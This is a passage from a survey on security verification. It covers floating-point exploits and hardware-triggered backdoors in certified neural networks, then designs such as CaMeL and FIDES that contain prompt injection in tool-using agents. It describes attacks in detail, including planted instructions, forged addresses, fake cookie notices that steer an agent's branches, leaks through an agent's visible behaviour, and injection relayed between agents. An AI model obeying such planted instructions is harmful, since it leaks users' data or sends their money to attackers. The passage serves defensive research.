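Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to attack small image classifiers. They took 64 images that a verifier had certified as robust and dimmed each one until the verifier only just accepted it. They then looked within the certified range for an image that the network almost misclassified, and tried tiny random changes to it so that rounding errors would make the network misclassify it. They tested each image with five ways of running the network, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in half of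 the cases that used the fastest method, which also rounds least accurately.

The experiment shows that the certificate is unreliable when an attacker chooses the input. It doesn't show that a typical certified image is at risk, because the dimmed images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier accepts. Jia and Rinard also designed a network that a second verifier certified as robust, and they found inputs that disproved this on all five implementations.

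Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks that detect which kind of machine they are running on. The sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

should equal 1. A processor that uses 64-bit numbers gets this right, but one that uses 32-bit numbers loses the 1 when it rounds and gets 0. A network can use such a difference as a switch, so that it behaves well in exact arithmetic and on some machines but misclassifies most inputs on others. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

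The machine running the model triggers such a backdoor, rather than the input. A dishonest supplier would need to know what hardware the customer uses, which an accomplice inside the customer's company could tell him. The company could then verify the model in its laboratory, find nothing wrong and install it on the processors that activate the backdoor. This attack does not require altering the hardware, unlike the one that divides a backdoor between a model and an altered chip.

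Jia and Rinard argue against relying on a safety margin, such as proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because an attacker who designs the network can magnify a tiny rounding error until it exceeds any such margin. Szász and colleagues stress that proving robustness in exact arithmetic helps only if the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

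The verifier could instead calculate bounds wide enough to include every possible rounding error, but this requires information about how the deployed software performs each calculation. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier whose guarantees hold under those conditions.

Both papers describe restricting the numbers that the network uses as more promising. For example, if every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the machine's error never exceeds 0.004, rounding each result to the nearest 0.01 removes the error, so the machine's results match the verifier's. However, developers have to build and train the network for this coarser arithmetic, and in 2020 Jia and Rinard found much less research on how to do that robustly.

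Other researchers want to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines whether existing tools for checking ordinary software can handle neural network code, including its rounding. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system that expresses the network and its certificates in one formal language, because converting a model between formats can introduce errors. A company could record exactly which software and processor a proof covers, then use hardware attestation, within the limits described earlier, to check that the live system matches.

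The competition has not fully solved the problem either. Since 2026 its organisers have run each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the verifier gets full points, but the result does not count against a competitor that claims to have proved that no counterexample exists.

### Attacks outside the specification

A proof can also be correct and hold on the real machine but establish the wrong property. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found exceptions in 35 of 36 networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the exceptions turned out to be acceptable, so the networks were not at fault and the property was too strict. A property that is too weak is harder to notice because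 the verifier reports success.

Katz and colleagues also did not prove that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. Their properties concern the scores a network gives to particular inputs. They do not cover an attacker who feeds false positions to the aircraft's sensors, since the network may respond correctly to an aircraft that isn't there. Each network also receives data about only one other aircraft, so when two approach together, the proofs do not rule out that the advice for avoiding one could put the aircraft in danger from the other.

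The same gap exists for the company's invoices. A certificate may guarantee that software reads an account number correctly despite small changes to the scan, but it doesn't stop a thief from printing his own account number on an invoice. The software reads that number correctly and the money goes to him. The company could close the loophole of two €9,000 transfers by proving that no supplier receives more than €10,000 a day without two approvals. But two insiders who have registered two fictitious suppliers could still collect €18,000 in a day, €9,000 through each, without violating the proven limit.

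## Limiting what an agent can do with untrusted text

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will respond to a hostile document, so some researchers restrict the software around the model instead. Debenedetti and colleagues did this in March 2025 with CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for agents that use tools. They assume that planted instructions will sometimes fool a model and try to limit the resulting harm.

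### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee tells her assistant to send a draft contract to Bob, at the address in Monday's meeting notes. An ordinary agent would read the notes itself, which exposes it to prompt injection. CaMeL divides the work between two models, an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how this works. A planning model receives only the employee's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

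```
notes = read_file("Monday's meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
contract = read_file("Draft contract")
send_email(address, contract)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It passes the notes to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. It then stores the reader's answer under the name "address". The planning model never receives the notes or the answer. If the notes also contain an instruction to forward the payroll file to a stranger, the reader may be fooled, but it can only return a wrong value.

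The interpreter labels every value with its origin and its permitted readers. When a program combines two values, the result inherits the restrictions of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rules. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a text derived from both. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

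Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. The policy for sending email might require every recipient to have permission to read the attachment.

### What the design guarantees

Under the guarantee stated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Hostile text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. Labelled data also cannot go anywhere the policy forbids.

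If CaMeL's plan contains no payment, an attacker cannot cause one by planting documents, no matter how many. This protection works without detecting the attack, but it assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

The guarantee is also weaker when the plan allows a wider range of actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. With CaMeL's policies switched off, attacks succeeded in two runs, even though the agent followed its plan.

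### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended it to systems of several agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when every agent used it. The researchers set no policies, so the improvement came from separating planning from reading.

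Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. They also combined each task with nine attacks. The attack totals differ because some runs did not finish.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
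| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The test used only 16 different tasks, so the 95 per cent interval for the lower completion rate is wide, from about 11 to 64 per cent. However, Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this type have also reduced task completion in other tests, by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo.

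They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts a task as failed if the defended agent would need a person's approval, while the undefended agent may do anything without asking. A careful company would make an undefended agent ask before important actions too.

The security scores also need careful interpretation. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that an ordinary plan for the task would never include. Attackers who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other 47, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks do not show how often they would succeed.

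These designs also use more tokens than defences that rely on training or detection, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar system in which using a second model adds calls, but keeping long untrusted texts away from the main model saves some tokens.

### Several sources with the same false address

Now suppose that a thief can edit the meeting notes, a calendar invitation and a message in the team's chat, and he puts the same false address for Bob in all three. None of them contains an instruction. Even if the planning model had written a program that sends the contract only when all three sources agree, the program would run exactly as planned and send the contract to the wrong address.

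CaMeL's guarantee still holds here, because it never covered whether a value is true. Whether the thief succeeds depends on the policy. If the policy requires the recipient to have permission to read the contract, the interpreter blocks the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with blocking altered recipient addresses in this way. But if the contract's label allows anyone to read it, or nobody has written a policy for email, the thief receives the contract.

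A stricter policy could refuse every address that comes from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, which comes from the same notes and has the same label. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, found a similar problem when he modelled an agent with CaMeL-style labels. The agent kept private data from the attacker only by also refusing to send the honest reply.

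An address taken from three untrusted documents is labeled untrusted even if they all agree, whether or not the thief forged them. Under a strict policy, corrupting more documents therefore doesn't help him, but the employee gets no benefit from three honest ones either. Corrupting more documents does help him if the system asks the employee to decide, because she may check the notes against the invitation, find the same address and approve it.

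In a simpler case from AgentDojo, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents. Garby and colleagues report that this attack also succeeded in the original tests of CaMeL, whose designers consider it outside the threats they set out to stop.

### Gaps in policies and requests for approval

Developers have to label every data source and write a policy for every sensitive tool, and they can make mistakes in both. Microsoft's system treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. Garby and colleagues found a fault in CaMeL's tracking, where inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made the result count as trusted.

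When a policy refuses an action, the system can ask a person to approve it. If these requests are frequent, people may start to approve them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that takes the policies into account when it plans. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to approve the email once instead of asking about each job. On AgentDojo, it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, the Microsoft design it builds on.

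Those tests contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that the user would approve every request on a task the agent completed. So the tests measured how often the agent interrupts people, but not whether people notice a false address. Approving a whole email is also riskier than approving single actions, because if an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list, the same approval covers it.

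Approving single actions can also fail if the main model can still make its own tool calls after reading hostile text. In Dongol's example, a user approves her reply to an email, and the system treats this as permission to send any one message. A planted instruction can make the model use that permission first to send private data, and the system then blocks her real reply. If the approval covers only the exact message, the model can't use it to send anything else.

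### Leaks through visible behaviour

A program can reveal private information without sending it. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan queries the reader and, depending on the answer, sends an outsider one of two harmless fixed replies. A planted instruction makes the reader's answer depend on the user's private notes. Both replies pass the policy because neither contains anything private, but the outsider learns something about the notes by seeing which one arrives.

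CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels a value with the conditions that led to it. Dongol did not model this mode, but Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL tracks conditions. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the clearing step, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. If a later step sends an email only when the flag is still "rich", the email reveals that the balance is high.

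Repeated yes-or-no answers can leak a lot of information, even though each one leaks little. CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its labels do not cover, so each attempt can reveal whether a policy blocked it. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify an eight-digit account number, because they can distinguish 2²⁷ (about 134 million) values and the account number has only 100 million possible values.

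Exploiting these leaks is harder than carrying out an ordinary prompt injection. The planning model writes the program without reading the attacker's text, so the attack works only on tasks where the model happens to write a program that leaks.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

A planning model cannot write the steps in advance if the user says, "Do the jobs listed in this email." FIDES, which Kolluri and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), handles such tasks more flexibly than CaMeL. It hides untrusted results from the planning model but allows the model to inspect them. However, reading the full text makes everything in the model's context untrusted, which restricts what the agent may do next.

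Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have this problem at almost every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. The researchers count a task as solved if any of several attempts works, so a user who tries once may see a lower success rate.

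These branches give attackers more opportunities. For example, many plans include a step that closes cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. This attack, which the researchers call "branch steering", added no step to the plan. A policy on clicks is difficult to write because one click might log in and another might delete a file.

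*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a system that checks an agent's network requests. It can distinguish between operations on the same website if it has an approved map of what the site can do. It cannot check the meaning of free text or a value that never appears in a network request.

### Secure agents in an insecure system

Three agents that each use CaMeL can still form an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a co-worker a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, had its reader summarise it, and told a notification agent to send the summary, which still contained an instruction planted in the database.

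The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Each agent had followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost when the text passed between them.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps their labels attached. On the researchers' extended version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 0.2 per cent to zero. That difference is tiny, so the worked attack is better evidence than this result that the remedy is needed. Agents using multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

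### Deployment and machine-checked proofs

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. CaMeL seems to be further from everyday use. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an undated article by the security company Sophos, says that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists.

CaMeL also lacks a machine-checked proof. Its designers argued for its security but left a formal treatment to later work. Nikolaou and colleagues supply part of that treatment with a program that checks each plan before it runs. The program traces every path through a plan and can reject the example plan above because the recipient's address comes from an untrusted source. It can also require that a plan eventually take a particular action, such as closing an incident ticket. However, it does not check the interpreter, and its simplified treatment of loops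 can block safe plans.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a programming language for agents, and verified its interpreter with Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. They proved that untrusted data cannot affect any result labelled as trusted, except by influencing whether the program finishes. This holds for every program in the language, including those a model writes, unless the program deliberately relabels untrusted data as trusted.

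The Randori agent is allowed to relabel data, because some tasks are impossible otherwise. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures involved the payment file described above, which Randori had relabelled as trusted. Without relabelling, it blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks (26 of 48 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5). The proof also assumes that developers have labelled the sources correctly.

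Dongol used another proof checker, Isabelle, on simplified models of 25 agents. He compared each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan but never obeys hostile text. One theorem applies to systems that, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, permanently withdraw every tool a planted instruction could call. Under the theorem's assumptions, such an instruction can reveal only what the imaginary agent could also reveal. The theorem covers only information leaks, not other harms such as a payment to a thief's account.
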